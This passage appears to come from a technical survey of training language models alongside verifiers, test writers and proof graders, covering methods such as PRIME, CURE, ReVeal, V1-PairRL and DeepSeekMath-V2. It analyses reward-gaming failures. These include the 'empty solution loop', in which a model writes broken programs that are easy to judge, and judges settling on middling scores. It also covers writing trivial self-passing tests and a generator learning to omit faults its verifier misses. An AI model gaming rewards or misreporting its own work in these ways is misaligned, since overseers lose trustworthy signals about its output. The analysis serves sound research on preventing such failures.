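An earlier method, PRIME, gives better evidence on that question. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, also trained a verifier alongside a generator using known answers, but their verifier writes nothing. It is a language model whose probabilities serve as the judgement. The reward for each token y_t is

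r(y_t) = β log [π_verifier(y_t) / π_reference(y_t)]

where each π is the probability that a model gives the token after the preceding text. The reference can be a frozen copy of the starting model. With β = 0.05, a token to which the verifier gives a probability of 0.6 and the reference 0.3 earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. A token that the verifier considers less likely than the reference does earns a negative reward.

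The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, which a standard function turns into a predicted probability that the answer is right. After each batch, the generator's new solutions are labeled using the answer key, and supervised learning trains the verifier to predict these labels. The generator then trains on both the token rewards and the answer key. After 240 steps, it averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained with the answer key alone.

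Cui and colleagues also trained a verifier in advance on 500,000 solutions from other models, then compared a frozen copy with one they kept updating. They measured how often each verifier scored a right solution above a wrong one. The frozen verifier's accuracy started high and gradually fell as the generator trained, while the updated verifier's accuracy rose. This directly measures a fixed verifier falling behind a single generator, although it tracks the ranking of pairs, not the false-positive rate. The generator also did better with the updated verifier. The best results came from a verifier that had no advance training and began as a copy of the generator's starting model. The team suspects that this verifier stayed suited to the generator's solutions because it shared the generator's starting point and then learned only from those solutions.

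*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When the verifier was frozen, its error rate rose as the generator improved, and results on all five benchmarks were worse than when both models were trained. But a frozen verifier can still be useful. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a generator learned to revise its work using written feedback from a trained, frozen verifier, while the answer key supplied the reward. The generator's first-attempt accuracy rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving it. These experiments suggest that a fixed verifier helps if it starts out good enough, but becomes less accurate as the generator changes.

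Tango beat PRIME on every benchmark when the team trained both for 200 steps with the same data and starting generator. The team credits reinforcement learning, which lets the verifier develop longer reasoning, and the randomness in its written verdicts, which should make them harder to exploit. In the experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model exploited a verifier error that always occurred but not one that occurred half the time, which gives some support to the second explanation. But randomness doesn't help when a verifier makes the same mistake on every attempt. Tango's verifier also writes out its reasoning, while PRIME's does not, so the comparison can't show which change mattered.

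*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticizes verifiers like PRIME's for learning from labels on whole solutions but then having to score partial ones. Tango has a similar problem because it also uses step verdicts that were never checked against labels.

### One model in both roles

Training a single model to both solve problems and verify solutions takes less compute than training Tango's pair of models. Its solutions and its verdicts are both graded against the answer key. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) and *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) both describe models that learn the two tasks at the same time, which makes it hard to tell what each task contributes.

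Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained solving and checking separately in models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Over 1,000 steps, they rewarded one copy of each model only for solving problems and another only for checking its own answers. In verification training, the model answers a batch of questions, and the team labels the answers right or wrong using an answer key. The team discards malformed answers and questions that the model never gets right, then selects equal numbers of right and wrong answers from a variety of questions. The model sees each question with one of its answers and earns a reward for correctly judging whether that answer is right. Balancing the answers guards against the model learning to call every answer wrong early in training, when most are wrong, or to call every answer right later,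 when most are right.

Models rewarded only for verifying answers solved problems about as well as models rewarded for solving them. The team also tried three ways of combining the tasks. One mixed both in every training step, as in the earlier work. Verify-Init used 400 steps of verification training followed by 600 steps of generation training. Verify-Alter alternated between the two, with each verification phase using answers from the preceding generation phase. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

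| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Verification only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| Verify-Init | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Verify-Alter | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Verify-Alter beat generation-only training at every size, but by no more than 2.5 points, and it needs extra computation. At 3 billion parameters, verification alone did just as well. Verification training also shortened the models' reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per answer, compared with 4,458 after generation training.

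Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to check improves solving because the model becomes better at noticing its own mistakes as it works. To test this, they used another model to insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and found that the verification-trained model recovered more often than the untrained or generation-trained ones. There may also be a simpler explanation. A model often has to solve the problem again to judge an answer, so rewarding correct judgements partly rewards correct solving. Verification-only training still depends on known answers, because the answer key is used to label every example.

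The main comparison leaves out the models before training, so it doesn't show how much either kind of training added. A smaller experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model includes them. On MATH-500, taking the most common of many answers gave 52.2% before training, 54.2% after generation training and 55.2% after verification training. At this size, verification training matched generation training, which added only 2 points.

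Training a model to solve problems improved its checking less than training it to verify solutions did, at least in the smaller models. The team tested this by having each model judge solutions written by a different model. Generation training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, from 45.6%, while verification training raised it by 16.7. In the 3-billion-parameter model, generation training lowered accuracy by 4.6 points and verification training raised it by 5.9. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were almost equal, at 4.4 points from generation training and 5.0 from verification training. The difference may therefore be limited to small models, and the team tested nothing larger than 7 billion parameters.

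Verification training also made the smallest model's verdicts on its own answers useful. Adding them to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. After generation training, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and raised it by only 0.2 on OlympiadBench.

### Switching on verification when progress stalls

Chen's team chose its schedules by hand. The Chinese technology company Meituan used a more flexible schedule for LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, an open model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for each token. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), training switches to a verification phase when the generator shows signs of stagnating or settling into a local optimum. The model then evaluates its own recent attempts.

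Verification is usually easier than solving, so the model can still earn rewards after its solving stops improving. But easy rewards also encourage shortcuts, so Meituan concentrates verification on difficult cases and ties the influence of verification to the quality of the solutions being checked. The report doesn't specify the shortcuts. Perhaps a model playing both roles would gradually produce more obviously wrong solutions because they are easy to judge, and linking the two rewards would discourage that.

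Meituan reports that the verification phases sped up training and improved the model's solutions, but gives no figures and no comparison with a run without them. Three of Chen's co-authors work at Meituan, so the two reports aren't independent evidence. Meituan did find self-verification practical in LongCat, which is eighty times larger than Chen's largest model, but how much it contributed there is unknown.

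## Code: program writers trained with test writers and program judges

RL Tango trained its verifier using known answers, but had no way to check the verifier's verdicts on individual steps. Code allows a firmer check, because running a program shows what it does on a given input. A unit test pairs an input with the output a correct program should produce, so a computer can check whether a program passes without anyone's judgement. This check is narrower than the rules of Go, because someone has to work out the expected output, and if they get it wrong, the test rejects correct programs. A correct test can also be too easy to catch a wrong program.

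A language model can still write good tests, because writing a test is often easier than solving the problem. The model can choose a small input and work out the correct output without running a program. The same test can also check any number of programs, while a verifier that reads solutions has to examine each one separately.

### CURE: running every program against every test

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. The model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests for each training problem, and it saw only the problem, not the programs, when it wrote a test. CURE then ran every program against every generated test and against a set of trusted tests that came with the problem, and recorded the results in a table.

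A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and CURE counts it as correct if it passes them all. The reward for a generated test is

a × W − w

where W is the number of wrong programs in the batch and w is the number of wrong programs that pass the test. The factor a is 1 if every correct program passes the test and 0 otherwise. A test that accepts all the correct programs thus earns a point for every wrong program it catches. A test that rejects even one correct program earns nothing for its catches and loses a point for every wrong program it accepts.

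The formula follows from how the trained model uses its tests. It writes several programs and keeps the one that passes the most of its own tests, so a good set of tests is one that ranks correct programs above wrong ones. Let p be the probability that a generated test is right, e₁ the probability that a wrong program passes a right test, and e₀ the probability that a wrong program passes a faulty test. A correct program passes every right test and fails every faulty one, so its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

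μ = p(1 − e₁) − (1 − p)e₀

If μ is positive, the correct program almost certainly scores higher given enough tests. With m tests, the chance that it doesn't is at most exp(−μ²m/8). The reward is an estimate of μ for a single test, multiplied by W.

This argument assumes that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes everything. A model that misreads the problem may write wrong programs and faulty tests that agree with each other, and more tests based on the same misreading won't help.

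Suppose the problem is to find the largest number in a list. Program A is correct. Program B starts its running maximum at 0, so it fails when every number is negative. Program C returns the last number. The model writes three tests, and the third is faulty because the correct output for its input is 9.

| Test | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 → 3 | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 2 − 2 = 0 |
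| −5, −2, −7 → −2 | pass | fail | fail | 1 × 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 4, 9, 6 → 6 | fail | fail | pass | 0 × 2 − 1 = −1 |

Normalized as in GRPO, these rewards become −0.27 for the easy test, +1.34 for the test with negative numbers and −1.07 for the faulty test. Training therefore favours the test with negative numbers and discourages the other two, the faulty one strongly and the easy one slightly. A simpler reward based only on whether all correct programs pass would score the easy test and the test with negative numbers equally. Faulty tests also matter after training. Here, programs A and C each pass two of the three tests, so the number of tests passed can't be used to choose between them.

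### What CURE takes as given

CURE needs no reference programs for training, which its developers stress because correct solutions are expensive to collect. It does need trusted tests. The team trained on 4,500 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems. The tests supplied with each problem determined which programs counted as correct, and those labels determined which generated tests earned a reward. CodeContests also includes reference programs, but the team used them only in evaluation, to measure the accuracy of tests.

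Gaps in the trusted tests therefore affect both roles. If none of these tests used a list of negative numbers, program B would count as correct and earn full reward. The test that exposes B would then earn 0 instead of 2 for rejecting a "correct" program, no better than the easy test. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example, in which a program for finding three numbers that sum to zero passed all the human-written tests but mishandled duplicates. The test writer learned to try lists that expose the bug, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, only after further training.

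The table gives CURE's results before and after training, averaged over five programming benchmarks. For the last column, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests and submits the program that passes the most tests.

| Starting model | Correct tests | Correct programs, one attempt | Correct programs, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3% → 60.0% | 30.2% → 34.5% | 36.5% → 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.2% → 82.9% | 35.8% → 42.1% | 45.2% → 53.8% |
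| Qwen3-4B | 52.4% → 78.5% | 63.4% → 64.9% | 69.0% → 70.8% |

Tests improved far more than programs did. On problems from the competition site Codeforces, the 14-billion-parameter model's tests went from 21% correct to 82%, while its programs went from 7% to 12%. The verification advantage, here the difference between the last two columns, grew with training, unlike in Song and colleagues' experiments. It rose from 6.3 to 11.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 9.4 to 11.7 for the 14-billion one. It barely changed for Qwen3-4B, a stronger reasoning model that trained for 50 steps instead of 350. The best-of-16 figures come from a single run per benchmark, so small differences mean little.

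Wrong programs passed 42.2% of right tests and 14.7% of faulty ones with the simpler reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% with CURE's. If 80% of the tests were right in both cases, μ would be 0.43 with the simpler reward and 0.49 with CURE's.

These gains are over untrained models, and ordinary reinforcement learning would account for some of them. When the team trained the 14-billion-parameter model only to write programs, its tests did not become more accurate, and it benefited less from choosing among its own programs. The best comparison for single attempts is in *Code-A1*, which trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written tests and by a self-play method resembling CURE. Averaged over three benchmarks, the models scored 56.2%, 65.1% and 70.4% after ordinary training, and 55.9%, 64.7% and 70.4% after self-play. Learning to write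 tests seems to help a model more in choosing among its programs than in writing them.

*Code-A1* uses separate models to write programs and tests. The test writer sees the program and gets a higher reward when its tests make the program fail. A single model in both roles could exploit this access by writing trivial tests that its own programs pass, since the reward for passing would make up for the penalty for weak testing. The separate models beat ordinary reinforcement learning by at most 1 point. They also need more ground truth than CURE, because a reference program checks every generated test.

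### Removing the trusted tests

In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model without trusted tests or reference programs. Their method finds a group of programs and tests that agree, treats those programs as probably correct, and rewards the model for writing more like them. Because a test that always passes would agree with every program, the method also rewards the model for writing tests that catch deliberately damaged copies of a program from that group.

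Agreement is weaker evidence than a trusted test. *CoSPlay* (2026) points out that a test every program fails may still be valid and expose a bug they all share. Fan's team also found that their rules for picking the trusted group became less accurate as training changed how reliable the programs and tests were. They therefore recalibrated the rules during training, using as few as ten labelled problems. For a 7-billion-parameter model, program accuracy rose by 14.5% in relative terms without labels and by 21.6% with recalibration, which was close to the result of training on trusted tests.

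### ReVeal: testing and revising over several turns

CURE uses tests to choose among finished programs, while *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities, uses them to repair a program. *ReVeal* trains one model to write a program and then write tests for it. A Python interpreter runs the tests and returns the expected output, the actual output and any error messages. The model uses this feedback to write a new program and new tests, for up to three turns during training.

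ReVeal uses more ground truth than CURE. Its 11,151 training problems come with both trusted tests and reference programs. During training, the reference program identifies faulty tests, so the model never revises a program because of one. After training, the model has no reference program and has to rely on its own tests.

The whole attempt earns a reward based on how many trusted tests the final program passes, and each turn also earns its own reward. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the trusted tests, the model writes four tests of which three are right, and the revised program passes 70%. The first program earns 0.4 and the revision earns the improvement, 0.3. The tests earn 0.75 for their accuracy plus the same 0.3 for helping to produce the revision. The accuracy reward applies only to the text of the tests. If it also applied to the program written before them, a bad program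 could earn reward because good tests followed it.

The main model was DAPO-Qwen-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The table gives its accuracy on CodeContests and on LiveCodeBench V6, a set of competition problems from February to May 2025.

| Training and number of turns used | LiveCodeBench V6 | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|
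| Starting model | 31.1% | 18.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 1 turn | 32.8% | 21.0% |
| ReVeal, 1 turn | 34.8% | 22.3% |
| ReVeal, 5 turns | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| ReVeal, 8 turns | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| ReVeal, 25 turns | 38.7% | 33.6% |

Accuracy continued to rise beyond the three turns used in training. On LiveCodeBench, it was 36.7% at turn 3 and about 2 points higher by turn 25. The benchmark has about 131 problems from those months, so that gain is only two or three problems, but the rise on CodeContests was much larger. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a single turn also improved with more turns, from 37.3% at one to 41.7% at eight.

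Extra turns alone don't explain the improvement. When Jin's team gave the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning the same interpreter and instructions, its LiveCodeBench accuracy was 33.4% after one turn and 33.0% after eight. The team credits ReVeal's gains mainly to its training in verification, but their experiments suggest that this training mattered less. ReVeal's program writer reached 36.8% after eight turns with the untrained model as test writer, only 0.9 points below the full system. The trained test writer did make revision safer. With it, the program writer never turned a correct program into a wrong one, whereas with the untrained test writer it did so for 1.3% of correct programs.

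### V1-PairRL: judging two programs at a time

In *V1*'s training method, V1-PairRL, a single model writes programs and then judges them in pairs by reading them, without generated tests. The team chose pairs because models that score programs one at a time tend to be too generous. On one problem, such a judge gave 12 of 16 programs the top mark of 10, although only four of the 16 were correct.

The judge gives each program in a pair a score from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to a number v between 0 and 1. Trusted tests supply a label y, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. The judge's reward for each program is 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. Its overall reward is the average for the two programs.

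Suppose one program is correct and the other is wrong. If the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.1, it earns 0.9. If it scores them 0.9 and 0.4, it earns only 0.45, because 0.4 is too far from 0. If it gives both programs 0.5, it earns nothing. Without the threshold, it would earn 0.5 every time it did this, and the team found that the judge settled on such middling scores, which don't show which program is better.

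Training on the judge's reward also led to what the team calls the "empty solution loop". If the model trains on pairs of wrong programs, it can get nearly full reward for judging by writing empty or obviously broken programs and scoring them near zero. GRPO can't correct this once every program in a group gets zero reward. The judge appears highly accurate while the program writer collapses. Jin and colleagues warn of the same danger for any system that rewards a model for judging its own work.

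V1-PairRL prevents the loop by training the judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. The model therefore gets no judging reward on a problem until it writes a correct program for it. But because the judge is never trained on pairs of wrong programs, it is probably better suited to choosing the best of several programs than to deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

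The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 24,000 programming problems. For a fair comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning used eight programs per problem, while V1-PairRL used four programs and four judgements. On single attempts, without any judging, V1-PairRL scored 2.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench V5, 2.7 on V6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. These gains agree with Chen and colleagues' finding in mathematics that learning to check can improve solving, but contrast with the self-play result in *Code-A1*. Compared with inventing a small test, judging a program may require more of the reasoning needed to write one.

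Comparing programs in pairs also made the judge more useful. When the model wrote 16 programs and compared 32 pairs to choose one, it solved 53.9% of LiveCodeBench V5 problems, while a model co-trained to score programs one at a time solved 47.4%.

V1-PairRL's judge never runs the programs, so it can be misled by how they look. The self-rewarding models discussed later have the same weakness and accept wrong programs without running them. The team separately tested pairwise judging on real software, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without extra training. The model chose working repairs 33.3% of the time when it compared them in pairs and 28.3% when it scored them singly. But appearance misled it on one bug in the web framework Django, where it preferred an elaborate repair across two files, which introduced new errors, to a short one that worked.

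## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof writer trained with its grader

A computer can test a program by running it on an example, but it can't run a proof written in ordinary language. Comparing final answers with an answer key doesn't help much either. Every attempt to prove that there are infinitely many primes ends with that statement, whether or not the proof is valid. When a problem has a numerical answer, faulty reasoning can still reach it.

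Training on known answers also leaves models poor at judging proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) observed that such models often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. A model with such a high false-positive rate has almost no verification advantage on proofs.

DeepSeekMath-V2, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in November 2025, is an attempt to create that advantage. The team trained a verifier on grades from human experts, used the verifier to train a generator, and repeated the cycle, gradually handing more of the grading to the models.

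### Learning to grade from experts

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then graded a sample on a three-point scale:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
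- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or severe gaps

A proof that cites a published result without proving it can't score 1.

The verifier sees the problem, the proof and the grading rules, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults it finds and then gives a score s′. If the expert's score was s, the verifier earns

1 − |s′ − s|

provided its response follows the required format. For a proof that the expert scored 0, a verifier score of 0 earns 1, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 and a score of 1 earns nothing.

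This formula can favour middling scores. Suppose that, as far as a verifier can tell, a proof has a 40% chance of being perfect (a score of 1), a 40% chance of being worthless (0) and a 20% chance of deserving 0.5. Answering 0.5 earns 0.6 on average, while answering 0 or 1 earns 0.5. The V1-PairRL team saw its judge settle on middling scores under a similar reward, and added a threshold to prevent it. Shao and colleagues don't mention this problem, which would be harder to notice in their system because 0.5 is also a legitimate grade.

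### Meta-verification: checking the grader's objections

The score reward has a more serious loophole. Suppose a proof has a gap in its last step, and the expert scored it 0. A verifier that misses the gap but objects to a correct step in the middle still earns full reward if it gives a score of 0. RL Tango's verifier was also free to make mistaken objections, but they matter more in DeepSeekMath-V2 because the model uses objections to revise its proofs. An invented fault could lead it to change a correct step.

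To close the loophole, the team added meta-verification, which checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and justify its score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are invented and 0.5 if only some are. An analysis with no invented faults gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults it reports.

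The team then trained the verifier again, multiplying the score reward by the meta-verifier's grade. The table shows the reward the verifier would get for different analyses of the proof with the gap.

| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the gap, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a fault, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
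| Finds the gap and invents another fault, scores the proof 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Finds no fault, scores the proof 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from an explicit rule that the meta-verifier must treat an analysis reporting no faults as reasonable, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This makes the meta-verifier's task easier, since it only has to confirm or refute specific objections, not search for new ones. But only the score reward penalizes a missed fault, so protection against missed faults depends on the accuracy of the scores used as labels.

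On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. But these quality grades came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to get high grades from it, so part of the rise may be over-optimization of the kind Gao and colleagues measured. Expert grades of the analyses before and after training would have settled the question, but DeepSeekMath-V2 doesn't report any.

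Models do sometimes reject invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to judge 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics, which experts had annotated in full. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its reasons also had to match the experts' annotations. The average drop across models was 12.3 points. These proofs are harder to judge than usual because the team left out the ones on which an automatic verifier gave consistent verdicts.

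Kong, Wu and colleagues also trained a verifier with a meta-verification reward, but their meta-verifier compared each analysis with an expert's, so it could penalize missed faults as well as invented ones. Its grades agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. However, this method needs an expert's analysis of the proofs used in training, and the team collected about 2,000.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

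The generator's main reward is the verifier's score for its proof. But when the team asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore made self-assessment part of the training. After each proof, the generator writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives itself a score s′. If the verifier's score is s and the meta-verification grade of the self-assessment is m, the generator earns

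0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

as long as the format is right.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports the real faults, gives 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | Reports no faults, gives 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Reports the real faults, gives 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | Reports no faults, gives 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Reports no faults, gives 1 | 1 |

A worthless proof can earn a reward of at most 0.24, and a partly successful one always earns at least 0.38. The generator therefore can't gain by writing bad proofs that are easy to assess, which is how the "empty solution loop" in V1-PairRL arose. When every proof in a group is worthless, the generator can still learn to recognize its failures, because accurate self-assessments earn more than inaccurate ones.

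But accuracy in this formula means agreement with the verifier. Suppose the generator can detect a fault in its own proof that the verifier misses, so s = 1. The generator earns at most 0.88 if it reports the fault and gives itself 0.5, but earns 1 if it reports no fault. Training would then teach it to leave out faults that the verifier can't see, and both would pass the same faulty proofs. The formula encourages honesty only while the verifier is at least as good at finding faults as the generator.

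### Labelling new proofs automatically

As the generator improves, it writes proofs whose faults the verifier may miss on a single reading. These are the most useful proofs for training the next verifier, but they also take experts the longest to grade. The team first helped the experts by giving them several verifier analyses of each proof to review. Reviewing an analysis is exactly what the meta-verifier does, so they went on to automate the whole procedure:

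1. The verifier writes n independent analyses of the proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the model writes m meta-verification assessments. The analysis counts as confirmed if a majority support it.
3. If at least k of the analyses that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. In any other case, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

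For example, with n = 8, m = 5 and k = 2, five of the eight analyses might find nothing wrong, one might give 0.5 and two might give 0. If the meta-checks confirm both analyses that gave 0, the proof gets the label 0, even though most analyses found no fault. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is left out.

The procedure gives objections more weight than approvals because a subtle fault is easy to miss. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a fault, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once and an 86% chance of finding it at least twice, but a majority vote among them would nearly always miss it.

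Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a simpler version of this idea that rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a fault. On olympiad proofs, it improved steadily with more checks, while majority voting barely improved. In another version, the model checks the whole proof and then smaller and smaller parts of it. This cut GPT-5-mini's false-positive rate from about 32% to 16%, while its true-positive rate fell from 92% to 86%.

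The same team then read the objections in some cases where a model had rejected a proof that human graders had marked as correct. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the human graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors, and two were nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Without a meta-check, a weak verifier would therefore mislabel many good proofs as bad because of faults it had invented. The nine critical errors also show that human grades of proofs are an imperfect standard, and they probably become less reliable as the errors get subtler.

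Repeated checking only helps with faults that the verifier finds at least occasionally. If each analysis has a 1% chance of finding a fault, all 64 analyses will miss it more than half the time. If the verifier never recognizes a certain kind of fault, every analysis passes the proof, the label is 1, and the next round trains the verifier to accept that fault.

In the last two iterations, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgements in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate. By then, experts influenced the labels for new proofs indirectly, through the earlier grades that the verifier and meta-verifier had learned from.

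### Passing abilities between the two roles

Each iteration trains the verifier first. The generator then starts as a copy of the trained verifier and is trained to write proofs, which the verifier grades. From the second iteration on, the verifier starts from a model that can both grade and write proofs. DeepSeekMath-V2 creates this model by rejection fine-tuning, which means sampling many outputs and training only on the ones that pass a filter.

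The generator and verifier therefore have separate weights while the generator trains, but both come from the same earlier model, so skills and misconceptions can pass from one to the other, much as they do when a single model plays both roles.

The verifier changes only between rounds, so the generator also has a whole round to find proofs that the verifier overrates. The next verifier can learn from these proofs only if repeated checking exposes their faults or an expert sees them.

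### Results in 2025 and who graded them

For contest problems, the final generator both wrote and graded the proofs. It first wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight analyses, preferring those that reported faults, and wrote a new proof from each proof-analysis pair. This repeated until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds.

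| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 problems, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a competition for North American undergraduates | 118 of 120 points | Experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's national high-school league | Higher scores than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | DeepSeek's own verifier |
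| 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist | Proofs improved over as many as eight attempts | DeepSeek's own verifier |

Both olympiad results were at gold-medal level, and the best human score on the Putnam was 90. The expert grades are the best evidence that the generator and verifier had not drifted together. Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs passed all 64 checks on the problems it fully solved, and that on the others it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This evidence covers only 24 problems, and the team doesn't say how many exceptions there were. Passing all 64 checks is also much harder than passing one.

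DeepSeek's experts also graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, and gave them 80.2%. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that another DeepSeek model graded the same proofs and gave them 78.6%. On the harder half of the problems, the experts gave 61.9% and the judge model gave 57.7%. The agreement is reassuring, although a judge from the same company may miss some of the same errors as DeepSeekMath-V2.

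The results graded by DeepSeek's own verifier are much weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy this line of verifiers, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so its higher scores could reflect better proofs or a better fit to the grader. The improvement with revision is ambiguous for the same reason. Both tests also relied on majority votes, which Huang and colleagues found nearly useless for catching errors.

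The team wanted to preserve the verification advantage as the generator improved, but they don't report the advantage after each iteration. They also didn't train a generator against a verifier frozen after the first round. The contest results therefore show that the whole procedure produced a strong proof writer, but not how much retraining the verifier contributed. Cui and colleagues tested PRIME with both frozen and updated verifiers, which provides better evidence on that question, though only for problems with known answers.

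A fixed grader can also train a proof writer if it has more information. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) consider DeepSeek's method expensive and hard to reproduce, partly because it needs human judgements at several stages. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion, and then trained it using GRPO with a fixed grader. The grader had a detailed marking scheme for each problem, written by Gemini 3 Pro. The model scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench, and 57% when it could reason for up to 2 million tokens per problem. It learned its initial proof-writing from a co-trained system, so the result doesn't show that co-training is unnecessary. Reference solutions are another source of extra information, and *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* describes how a verifier can learn from them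 to find flaws.

### Proof writing in late 2026

AI proof writing has advanced quickly since then. At the IMO in July 2026, dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems had each scored 35 the year before. A model from Huawei also got a perfect score in 2026, according to 24 Канал's *Математичний тріумф машин* (2026). On First Proof, a June 2026 set of ten research-level problems, the best model solved six or seven, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

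In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. The version in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages, which they judged too long to publish.

Lean's developer community confirmed the proof within a day, according to 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026). Its members checked that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent proof checkers accepted the result. No panel of experts could have graded 250,000 pages of prose in that time. Human experts did unpack an October 2026 AI proof of a weaker result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann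 Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), which describes this as unusual among recent AI proofs.

Models have made less progress at checking proofs in prose. On the proofs that Kong, Wu and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid ones and 62.1% of the invalid ones, so its T − F was only 0.34. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and 29.4% of the invalid ones, for a T − F of 0.49. Claude was still the better proof writer on undergraduate problems, scoring 59% to DeepSeek's 54%. So a strong proof writer isn't automatically a strong grader, though these models date from the first half of 2026 and newer ones may do better.

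### LeanPRM: formal checks as labels for proofs in prose

A formal checker can also supply the labels for training a verifier that reads ordinary language. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues did this in *LeanPRM* (October 2026). They started with about 17,800 theorems that already had formal statements. A Claude model wrote a proof of each theorem in numbered steps, giving every step in both prose and Lean. The team withheld Lean's results from the model because it would have used them to correct the mistakes they wanted to collect.

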